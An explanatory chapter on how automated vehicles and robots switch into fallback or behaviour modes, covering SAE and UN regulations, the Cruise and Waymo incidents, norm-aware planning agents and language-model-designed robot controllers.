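When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, the nearest place to stop on a busy road may be dangerous, so its designers have to specify where it stops as well as when. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for this and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

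The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The domain's boundary isn't always sharp. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may cross a short faded stretch by following the car in front, and prompt the driver to take over only if the lines stay faint for longer.

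A takeover request, or "request to intervene" in J3016, is an alert for the person in a level 3 car to take over promptly. The fallback is the response to a serious failure or to leaving the operational design domain. It ends with either a person driving or the car in a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may reach it by stopping in its lane, leaving traffic before stopping, or driving back to the depot. If a failure disables the driving system completely, a separate vehicle function stops the car in its path.

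The definition does not specify how low the risk must be. In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith criticises the term as ambiguous, because it can mean the state a car is able to reach or the state it ought to reach. For example, a car whose main computer has failed may be able to stop only in its lane, even if it ought to stop on the hard shoulder.

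### Ten seconds to take over

J3016 advises against the term "driving mode", but the sequence it describes is easy to draw as a set of modes. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives detailed rules for one such sequence. It covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, while the version in force since January 2023 permits lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

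| Current mode | Guard | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver switches the system on, and the road, driver and equipment pass every check | Automated |
| Automated | Driver overrides the system | Manual |
| Automated | Collision is imminent | Emergency manoeuvre |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Danger has passed | Automated |
| Automated | Motorway exit, roadworks, bad weather, a failure or an unavailable driver | Takeover request |
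| Automated | Severe failure | Minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| Takeover request | Driver takes over | Manual |
| Takeover request | No response after at least 10 seconds | Minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre | Driver takes over | Manual |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre | Car is at a standstill | Stopped |
| Stopped | Driver drives off | Manual |

The takeover request works like one of Beggs and Tucker's joint modes, because the system keeps driving while it prepares to hand over control. The system also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.

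The car monitors whether the driver could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must start a takeover request. The software must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. The table shows what happens if a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, assuming the system waits as long as allowed before requesting a takeover and then starts the manoeuvre as soon as allowed.

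| Time since last signs of availability | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Warning starts |
| 45 s | Takeover request starts |
| 49 s | Request becomes more insistent |
| 55 s | Minimum-risk manoeuvre starts, with hazard lights |
| 64 s | Car is at a standstill |

The last step assumes braking at 4 m/s², which the system should normally try not to exceed during the manoeuvre. By then the car has travelled about 2.1 kilometres with a sleeping driver. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the driver's exit, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so the request has to start at least 524 metres ahead. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once.

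The manoeuvre must end wherever the risk is lowest, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. A manufacturer may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so the capability of the fallback limits how fast the car may drive in its main mode.

Once the car has stopped, it must not move again without the driver's input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. The regulation also forbids the car to switch from automated driving to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed. This removes one source of mode confusion, since a driver who takes over knows they must do all the driving. But blinking and head movements show only that a driver is awake, and someone who has just looked up from a film may need more than ten seconds to understand the traffic.

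### The Cruise collision

A level 4 taxi has no driver to take over, so its software has to choose the fallback. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran such taxis in San Francisco. Its cars had five degraded states, ranked by how much driving ability remained.

| State | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
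| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slow down gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stop quickly in the lane |

A separate protocol handled collisions. It estimated the severity of the impact, partly from the type of object and the side of the car that was hit, and then chose a way to stop.

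On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering annex by the consultancy Exponent, which reconstructs the sequence from the car's data and video.

| Seconds from contact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
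|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | First stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | Car moves off to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Difference in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state | Not given |
| 8.8 | Final stop | 0 |

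To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but it listed the software's failure to predict that she might end up in the lane as a contributing factor. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would cross the car's.

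The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then drove forward about 20 feet (six metres) with the woman underneath. Exponent traces this second movement to two wrong values.

1. To find where an impact has occurred, the software looks at the object's tracked position just before contact. The laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.
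2. The car was already in the outermost lane, so this manoeuvre should have ended where it began. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software treated the position as unacceptable.

The software had also stopped classifying the object as a person. This did not affect the car's response, because the collision protocol treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. The designers had avoided relying on an uncertain classification, but the response still depended on the direction of the impact.

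The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the second movement. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As with the two Mars landers, the system followed its rules, but its data was false. Cruise had designed the pullover manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving vehicles. That is sensible when a stopped car would block traffic, but here any movement was dangerous. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

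Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of the annex omits the detailed rules for choosing a response. However, Exponent's findings are unfavourable to Cruise's software, and the video confirms the movement itself.

According to Cruise's investigation, an engineering director told colleagues about the second movement at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the collision. Staff who met regulators later that day did not mention the drag. They relied on a video to show it, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Koopman (2024), who analysed the same investigation, reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

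### Dark traffic signals

In the Cruise case, one car switched to the wrong fallback once. On the evening of Saturday 20 December 2025, many driverless taxis run by another company, Waymo, stopped in San Francisco after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Some of the cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

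In an account published three days later, Waymo explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes sent a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that answers came late, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion.

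SAE International calls this kind of help remote assistance. The person gives information or advice while the car's own software continues to drive. In one SAE example, a car stops for a large object in the road, and an assistant looks through the car's cameras and tells it the object is an empty bag. Remote assistance works well when such problems are rare and unconnected.

The system can break down when cars request confirmation faster than the assistants can answer. In an invented example, 600 cars are in the affected area and each asks for confirmation after every ten minutes of driving, which makes 60 requests a minute. If the assistants can answer only 40, the queue grows until just 400 cars are still moving, enough to produce 40 requests a minute. The other 200 stand at junctions, and each waits for about five minutes. If the cars asked only every 20 minutes, all 600 would produce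 30 requests a minute, and the assistants could keep up.

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was smaller, and would now give the software information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures. Fewer requests would shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that the software could usually manage without help. However, it doesn't show how many of those crossings a person had confirmed, so it is weak evidence about how safe the cars would be without confirmation.

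A car that has stopped to wait for an answer may be about to continue its trip, so it has not necessarily entered a minimal risk condition, but it can still block an ambulance behind it.

### No stop is safe on every road

The vehicle in the Simplex example was safe once it had stopped short of the wall. On a road, other vehicles keep moving and can hit a stopped car. Each fallback suits some situations and is dangerous in others.

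| Fallback | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once in the lane | After hitting a person, or when the car can no longer steer reliably | On a fast motorway or a railway crossing |
| Pull over | After a breakdown in moving traffic | With a person under or beside the car |
| Drive slowly to a parking place | With a minor fault | When the fault also affects braking or detection |
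| Wait for a remote answer | In an isolated, puzzling situation | When many cars ask at once or the network fails |

One remedy is to give the car several fallbacks and let it choose, but each choice needs a guard that relies on data. Cruise's software had the right fallback available but chose another because its data was false. The F-16 avoids this problem by using a single fixed recovery, which works because "up" is nearly always the right direction for an aircraft about to hit the ground, whereas a car has no equivalent direction.

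Designers can instead choose a default according to which mistake would be worse. On 5th Street, where the speed limit was 25 mph, staying still after hitting something would have blocked one lane, while moving could have injured or killed a person under the car. This favours staying still after any contact with something other than a vehicle until a person has checked. On a motorway at night, the same rule could cause a second, worse collision. The default could therefore depend on the type of road, although the Cruise case shows that the map may also be wrong.

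A default that relies on a remote person also has the same problem as in the power cut. An earthquake, for example, could knock objects into many cars, turn off the traffic signals and disrupt the mobile network within the same minute.

The number of cars matters because many can fail from the same cause. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of being stopped in the road at a given moment. On average one car is then blocking traffic, and if the stops are independent, ten or more at once would be extremely rare. But a power cut, a network failure, a faulty update or an error in a shared map may stop hundreds together. Testing one car at a time cannot reveal this risk. Operators could rehearse a city-wide failure in simulation, limit the number of cars to what their assistants could handle when many stop at once, and send cars to parking places as soon as an outage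 begins.

### What the 2026 regulation requires

Regulation 157 does not cover driverless taxis on city streets. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is Regulation 185, and a parallel global technical regulation serves countries with different approval systems, such as the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Regulation 157 took effect about seven months after its adoption on 24 June 2020. If Regulation 185 takes as long, it will take effect in late January 2027.

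The new regulation differs from the lane-keeping one, which sets fixed numbers of seconds. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that the new regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

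GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises proposed guidance that uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the fallback state. The guidance explains that the requirements set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop, for example, in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The fuller guidance was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September.

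This flexibility is reasonable, since no fixed manoeuvre would suit every road. But it leaves the hardest decision to the manufacturer, which sets it out in a safety case, and to whoever assesses that case. A regulator must check the safety case to learn whether a car would pull over with a person underneath it.

SAE International pointed out a related gap in April 2026, when it commented on the rules for reporting a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, and it does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a hundred cars could stop at dark junctions without a reportable failure of this kind, because each would have reached the condition, though other reporting duties might still apply. The FIA, the international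 motoring federation, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework and expects them to need further refinement (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

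## A rescue agent whose rule-following is set by a person

In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Glaze and Inclezan (2025) describe a design in which a person, the controller, sets how strictly a planning program obeys norms, which are rules about what it may or must do. The controller can change the setting in the middle of a task. A driverless taxi, by contrast, switches to a fallback when its own software detects a problem. Glaze and Inclezan have time-critical rescues in mind, where following every rule could take too long, but their examples are a robot that collects ores in a mine and an agent that moves between the rooms of a building.

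### Authorisations and obligations

The norms are in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, designed for agents in a changing environment. An authorisation states whether the agent may take an action. An obligation states that it must take an action, or must refrain from one. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, give examples of both for a self-driving car:

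¬permitted(drive(*I*)) if has_sign(*I*, stop), ¬has_speed(0)

obl(stop(*I*)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(*I*)

The authorisation forbids the car from driving through junction *I* if there is a stop sign and the car has not stopped. The obligation requires the car to stop at *I* while pedestrians are crossing.

Rules that contain the word "normally" can have exceptions. For example, the agent must normally stay out of a burning room, but a higher-priority rule lifts this obligation if the agent is wearing protective equipment.

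AOPL classifies actions without blocking them. An action is strongly compliant if the rules explicitly permit it, non-compliant if they forbid it, and underspecified if they do neither. The behaviour mode determines how the planner treats each class.

### Safe, Normal and Risky

Charles Harders and Inclezan introduced the three behaviour modes in 2023. Glaze and Inclezan add subgoals, which are parts of the overall goal. In the mine, each of the three ores is a subgoal.

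| Mode | What the planner optimises, in order | Non-compliant actions | Where the mining robot may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Subgoals completed, share of explicitly permitted actions, short plan | Never | Low-risk locations |
| Normal | Subgoals completed, short plan, share of explicitly permitted actions | Never | Low-risk and medium-risk locations |
| Risky | Subgoals completed, short plan | Allowed | Anywhere |

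Each item in the order matters only when plans tie on the items before it. A Safe agent would therefore take a longer route to include more actions that are explicitly permitted, whereas a Normal agent would include more of them only if that didn't lengthen the plan. A Risky agent ignores the norms but doesn't try to break them.

Glaze and Inclezan's published code for Normal mode departs from this definition because it ranks underspecified actions above explicitly permitted ones. The error has no effect in the mine scenario, where the norms contain only obligations.

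### The planner and the program around it

The planner uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them all. Here, each set describes a plan. The solver, clingo, receives five text inputs: a description of how the mine works, the starting situation, the norms, the current behaviour mode, and a record of what has happened so far.

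A Python program manages the simulation:

1. It sets a number, *n*1, to the time step at which the current mode begins. For the first mode, this is 0.
2. It combines the five pieces of text and runs the solver, which chooses exactly one action for every step from *n*1 onwards.
3. If the controller has scheduled a change of mode, the program keeps the facts and actions from before the change and discards the rest of the plan.
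4. It adds what it kept to the record, replaces the old mode's rules with the new mode's, and runs the solver again.

The agent therefore makes a complete new plan from the moment of each change. The Python program doesn't choose any actions, and its procedure would work in other domains too.

### One mine, three modes

In one scenario, the robot starts at location 14 in a grid of nine. The risk levels below follow from the solver's plans.

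| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10: gold, low risk | 11: iron, low risk | 12: low risk |
| Centre | 13: medium risk | 14: start, high risk | 15: low risk |
| Bottom | 16: low or medium risk | 17: silver, low risk | 18: low risk |

The robot must collect gold first, then silver, then iron. Two obligations express this: do not collect silver without having gold, and do not collect iron without having silver. Moving to a neighbouring location and collecting an ore each take one step.

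| Mode | Locations entered and ores collected | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11, 10, gold, 11, 12, 15, 18, 17, silver, 18, 15, 12, 11, iron | 14 |
| Normal | 11, 10, gold, 13, 16, 17, silver, 16, 13, 10, 11, iron | 12 |
| Risky | 17, silver, 14, 11, iron, 10, gold | 7 |
| Safe, then Normal from step 3, then Risky from step 7 | 11, 10, gold, 13, 16, 17, silver, 14, 11, iron | 10 |

The last row shows a run with two changes. Step numbering starts at 0, so the robot has just collected the gold when the controller switches it to Normal. The Safe plan would have needed 11 more steps because it goes round the right-hand side of the grid to avoid location 13. The new plan goes through 13 and needs nine.

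After the robot collects the silver, the controller switches it to Risky mode. The Normal plan had five steps left, and the new one has three because it crosses the high-risk location 14. Risky mode also permits collecting the ores in the wrong order, but only the iron is left, so the only rule the robot breaks in this run is the one about where it may go.

### Past actions and future changes

The program judges each action by the mode that applied when the robot took it. Glaze and Inclezan compare this to new laws, which usually don't apply to the past. Judging actions this way also prevents a mode change from leaving the robot without an acceptable plan. Suppose the robot breaks a rule in Risky mode by collecting the silver first, and the controller then switches it to Safe. Safe mode allows no violations, so counting the earlier one would rule out every plan.

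This invented run also shows a gap in the norms. The robot is at 17 with silver but no gold, and its shortest safe route passes the iron at 11 before the gold at 10. The obligation about iron requires only silver, so the robot may collect the iron before the gold. The two obligations produce the intended order only if the robot has obeyed them from the start.

The agent also plans as if its current mode will last, completing as many subgoals as that mode permits. In another scenario, the silver is next to the gold but in a medium-risk location. A Safe robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely. If the controller switches it to Normal, it collects the silver and waits again, because only Risky mode lets it reach the iron. A planner without subgoals would have to achieve the whole goal, so it would find no plan in Safe mode and might not collect even the gold.

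In Beggs and Tucker's joint modes, a system prepares for the next mode before entering it. The rescue robot has no incentive to prepare, because its ranking of plans doesn't reward actions such as moving closer to the iron while it waits, in case the controller relaxes its limits.

### Running times and a small user test

Glaze and Inclezan timed ten runs of each combination on a laptop. The table gives the average time in seconds for one of the ten mining scenarios. Any change of mode happens at step 2.

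| Starting mode | No change | Change to Safe | Change to Normal | Change to Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.68 | | 2.64 | 1.88 |
| Normal | 1.38 | 2.67 | | 1.76 |
| Risky | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.94 | |

Risky plans are the quickest to compute because the solver has fewer quantities to optimise. Each change adds another run of the solver.

In the building, plans without a change took between 6.9 and 9.7 seconds on average, and plans with one change took between 13.3 and 15.8. *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, by Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, had described the extra time for a change as small, but here it nearly doubled the total. The three modes took about the same time in the building, and Risky was sometimes slower than Safe, although Glaze and Inclezan write that the building results match those from the mine. A delay of several seconds doesn't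 matter in a simulation but could in a real rescue, where the map would also be much larger.

Six people tried the program's graphical interface and rated it 5 out of 5 for how easy it was to change modes and 4.5 for how well they understood the plans. The questionnaire did not test whether they could predict what the robot would do after a change or spot a faulty norm.

### The same goal under different limits

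Each of the delivery robot's modes has a different goal, such as reaching a house or charging the battery. The mining robot has the same goal in every mode, and the mode changes only which plans are acceptable and how the planner ranks them. Permission settings in coding agents similarly change the limits on a task without changing the task.

An observer who sees "recharge" on the delivery robot's display knows where the robot is going. The mining robot's "Safe" display shows only where the robot will not go, so the observer also needs the plan to know whether it is heading for gold or silver.

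The human controller's decision replaces a guard, so no sensor reading can trigger a change by mistake and there is no threshold to cause chattering. But the design depends on the controller noticing an emergency in time, and nothing checks whether a change is wise.

Tightening the limits can also be dangerous. The Safe rules forbid the robot from moving into a medium-risk or high-risk location, but allow it to stay in one. If the robot were in such a location and surrounded by others when the controller switched it to Safe, every way out would break a rule, so it would stay in danger.

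### Finding badly written rules

Glaze and Inclezan expect the software to be useful to policy makers, who could simulate agents with different attitudes to the rules and revise any rule that has unwanted consequences. Such simulations could reveal problems such as the gap in the order of the ores and the robot trapped in the danger zone.

A policy maker can find some faults without a simulation. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) describes a program that checks the rules for a given action and situation. The program reports when one rule permits an action that another forbids, when no rule covers the action, and when two "normally" rules conflict without a stated priority. These checks resemble the disjointness and coverage checks on the cruise-control table.

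The program also detects an obligation to do something forbidden. In Inclezan's example, a military officer may not command a mission they authorised, but must command any mission a superior orders them to command. An officer ordered to command a mission they authorised has to break one of these rules. The program shows the author both rules in plain English, along with the facts that bring them into conflict.

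Simulation can reveal faults in rules that pass all these checks. Inclezan and colleagues simulated a car under five modes, from "paranoid", which accepts only explicitly permitted actions, to "non-conforming", which ignores the rules. In some of the law-abiding plans, the car drove at 5 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, which would cause traffic jams. The paranoid agent found no acceptable plan in any of the 11 traffic scenarios, because traffic rules mostly list what is forbidden. In one building scenario, a cautious agent took ten steps instead of four so that it could unlock a door, an action the rules explicitly permitted.

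A minimum speed rule would prevent driving at 5 mph, but so would a planner that measured travel time instead of counting actions, and Inclezan and colleagues suggest adding travel time. A policy maker who sees an odd plan therefore has to determine whether the rule or the simulated attitude caused it.

### A more careful emergency mode

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) criticises Risky mode for treating all violations alike. In one of its traffic scenarios, a car in Risky mode drives on while pedestrians are crossing, because stopping would add a step to the plan.

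Emergency and non-emergency modes replace the earlier ones, and most traffic violations carry between 1 and 3 penalty points. Non-emergency mode minimises penalties first and travel time second, while emergency mode reverses this order. On one journey, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 points, while the non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs none. In both modes, a separate constraint forbids breaking the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses.

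With this constraint, the emergency car stops for the pedestrians, but it approaches them at 85 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. The model allows this because it doesn't include braking distance and the constraint covers only what the car does at the crossing. On a real street this plan could kill someone, although Tummala and Inclezan say the plans prevent harm to humans.

### Assumptions of the simulation

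Inclezan and colleagues assume that every action has a predictable result, that the agent has complete information about the starting situation, and that the rules are unambiguous. This lets them study modes separately from other difficulties in planning. The mining simulation also treats the risk map as correct and fixed. In a real mine, a tunnel marked low-risk could collapse during the rescue, and a robot in Safe mode that relied on the old map would plan a route through it. Glaze and Inclezan's program makes a new plan only when the mode changes, so the collapse would not trigger one.

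The same assumptions limit what the simulation can show about people. A simulated agent searches for the best plan, whereas a person in a hurry may misremember a rule or take the first route that comes to mind. Inclezan and colleagues thought their "pragmatic" mode, which takes the shortest plan without violations, seemed closest to general human behaviour, but they did not compare it with data on people.

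Policy makers would also need to know why an agent chose a particular plan. Merhout and Inclezan's program explains a choice by forcing the opposite one and listing the rules that the new plan breaks. For the mining robot, it could show that going through location 13 would break a Safe rule.

In a test of the program, 12 people read two explanations about a hospital's nurse schedule, and nine found each one clear on first reading. One explanation for why a nurse called Howard did not have a day shift was that "all possible schedules" with that shift would violate the hospital's policies. The program had not checked them all, because it stopped searching when five seconds passed without a new schedule. A note added that other schedules might violate different policies, but did not mention that one might violate none.

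## Robot controllers whose modes are designed by a language model

People designed the modes of every system described so far. In *LEMCA*, Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman (2026) instead have a language model propose modes for a robot and a simulator test each one. They want to reduce the resources a robot uses by giving each mode only the sensing and computing it needs.

A robot may need frequent laser scans and careful planning in a crowded corridor, but in an empty one it could follow the wall with very little of either. Engineers often build a single controller for the whole task, a design that Krishna and colleagues call monolithic. The robot then uses as much sensing and computation throughout the task as the hardest phase requires. Controllers with modes can avoid this waste, but experts have had to design them by hand for each task.

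Earlier work from the same laboratory suggests that the waste is large. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) withheld sensor data from trained controllers in seven simulated tasks. Most performed just as well when they sensed only every fifth step. In three tabletop tasks, such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, performance barely fell when the robot sensed only once, at the start. However, these simulations had perfect sensors and predictable physics, which make sensing less valuable. In a toy example where the robot sometimes moved in a random direction, sensing less often did more harm.

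### The four parts of a design

A LEMCA design consists of:

- a list of modes
- the sensors and computing that each mode may use
- transition rules
- a rule that chooses the first mode from the starting situation

The search looks for the design with the lowest expected cost

*R* = E[∑ *C*(Γ(*σ*ₜ))]

among those whose expected total reward *J* is at least a required level *ε*. Here *σ*ₜ is the mode at step *t*, Γ(*σ*ₜ) is the set of resources it uses, and *C* is their cost for one step.

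One test task shows why the mode matters. A robot must steer a point into a small disk and keep it there. The point's actual motion can differ from the command by up to 25% of the commanded speed, so the robot needs sensors to correct its course. Once the point is inside the disk, the robot can command a speed of zero, and the point stays where it is. A controller with full information keeps the point in the disk for about 456 of the 500 steps, so the robot needs sensors for only about 44 steps. A monolithic controller uses them for all 500.

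### A search over programs

The search starts with 10 to 25 monolithic designs, depending on the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then edits the designs, which are Python programs. Each generation adds three new designs, and the search runs for 8 to 20 generations.

1. The search program draws five designs at random and selects the best. A design that meets the performance requirement beats one that doesn't, and between two adequate designs the cheaper one wins. The program repeats this until it has four different designs.
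2. The language model edits one of the four and uses the other three as inspiration. It sees the cost and performance of each, and a short log of what earlier designs have shown. One time in five, the prompt asks for a novel idea instead of an improvement.
3. The search program runs the new code on made-up inputs. If the code fails, the language model gets the error message and one chance to fix it.
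4. The simulator measures the cost and performance of a controller built to the new design.
5. The language model updates the log, and the new designs join the best 17 from the previous generation.

The language model uses the simulator's measurements to design the modes because, unlike language models that translate requirements into state machines, it has no correct table to reproduce.

Automated design of modes is older than language models. Chocolate, a method described in *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots*, assembles state machines from ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and conditions, such as a black floor, and tunes their parameters for each mission. In LEMCA, the language model can write any condition that Python can express about the simulated world.

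### Three stages of training

In the tasks with learned controllers, each mode has two neural networks. One chooses the robot's actions, and the other, the monitor, chooses the next mode. Both receive data only from the sensors that the mode may use, and the monitor also receives the latest action. But the written transition rules use exact facts from the simulator, such as the angle of a pole, which the robot's sensors do not report directly. Training therefore has three stages:

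1. The simulator applies the written rules exactly. Meanwhile, the controllers learn the task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.
2. The controllers stay fixed while the simulator continues to apply the rules. It records the mode, the sensor data and the next mode at every step, and the monitors learn to predict the next mode from the data.
3. The monitors stay fixed and take over the switching. The controllers then train again, to adapt to the monitors' decisions.

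The second stage blurs each switch over the neighbouring steps, which makes the switch easier to learn. The monitor's target for the new mode is 28% instead of 0% one step before the switch, and 72% instead of 100% at the switch.

### What the search found

The table describes some of the designs. The percentages in the first four rows show the required performance relative to that of a controller with full information.

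| Task | Required performance | Use of sensors in each mode |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a point into a disk | 44%, 66% or 98% | With costly position sensors: coarse direction and distance on the way, and a separate mode inside the disk |
| Swing up a pole on a cart and balance it | 74% | Better distance readings for the swing, noisier ones for balancing |
| Catch a ball tied to a cup | 72% | Four poor readings while the rope is nearly taut, more and better ones as the ball swings over the cup, none after the catch |
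| Keep a wheel spinning by striking it | 77% | Better readings to get the wheel up to speed, poorer ones between later strikes |
| Drive to a goal among obstacles | 80% of runs succeed, with a limit on collisions | Three modes, described below |

Krishna and colleagues compared these designs with monolithic ones that they found by trying many configurations (768 for the driving task). In most settings, the designs with modes cost at least 20% less than suitable monolithic designs. In the driving task, they cost about a tenth as much.

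That task takes place in a square 30 metres wide, with 5 to 20 fixed obstacles and up to 15 moving ones. The robot detects them with a noisy radar, and a planning algorithm simulates hundreds of possible paths to choose its course. The search found three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | No obstacle in sight | Plans less often and with less computing |
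| Alert | An obstacle comes near | Steers actively |
| Panic | An obstacle is dangerously close | Uses a lot of computing to react as fast as possible |

The resource use of a step is (*P* + *A*/2 + *K*)/*p*, where *P* is the radar's power, *A* is the area it covers, *K* is the amount of planning, and *p* is the number of steps from one plan to the next. *P*, *A* and *K* are measured relative to a low-resource setting. Krishna and colleagues give examples of one setting that uses 0.25 per step and another that uses 28. A robot that used the first for 90% of its steps and the second for 10% would average 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 28 ≈ 3 per step, about a ninth of what it would use with the second setting throughout. A tenfold reduction is therefore plausible when the hard phase is short and needs far more resources than the rest.

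The researchers calculated these costs from formulas they chose rather than from measured energy use, and different formulas lead to different designs. When Krishna and colleagues set the costs so that position sensors were competitive in the disk task, the search found a design that used more accurate position readings as the point approached the disk.

### Comparison with Bayesian optimisation

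Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose which settings to try next. It can tune the settings of a design but cannot add a mode or rewrite a rule. Krishna and colleagues therefore wrote four templates for the disk task, based on structures the language model had found, and left three to seven numbers to tune in each. They ran about 60 trials per target with each template.

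| Steps required in the disk | Result of Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|
| 200 | One template matched LEMCA's cost after about 48 trials |
| 300 | No template matched it |
| 450 | One template matched it and another did slightly better, after about 30 trials |

Bayesian optimisation had a head start because the language model had already found the templates' structure. LEMCA evaluated 10 starting designs and 24 new ones for each target, so Bayesian optimisation with the right template was about as quick at the strictest target. But an engineer wouldn't know in advance which template was right, and trying all four took about 200 trials per target. Speed matters because each evaluation in the pole, cup and wheel tasks takes about half an hour on a data-centre graphics processor.

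Krishna and colleagues also tested parts of the search separately in the driving task. When the language model edited one design at a time or worked in a single long conversation, the final designs scored about 50% to 60% worse. Keeping a population of designs therefore helped, while removing the log made no clear difference. They ran each version only three times per target. Every version used the same language model, so the test doesn't show how much the model's knowledge contributed compared with, for example, random edits.

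### Which parts a person can read

A finished design is a readable program with explicit conditions for each transition between modes. The program checks the conditions in order and follows the first that holds, so it picks only one transition even when several conditions hold. A reader has to take the order into account, because swapping two lines could change what the robot does.

In the driving task, the written rules run directly on the radar data, so an engineer can read exactly what makes the robot change mode. *EvoSignal* (2026) applies the same principle to traffic lights. A language model writes readable control programs in advance, and they then run without it. Readable rules can still act on false data. The simulated radar produces an average of one false detection per scan, which could put the robot into panic mode when nothing is nearby, but the engineer could trace the mistake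 to a particular condition and reading.

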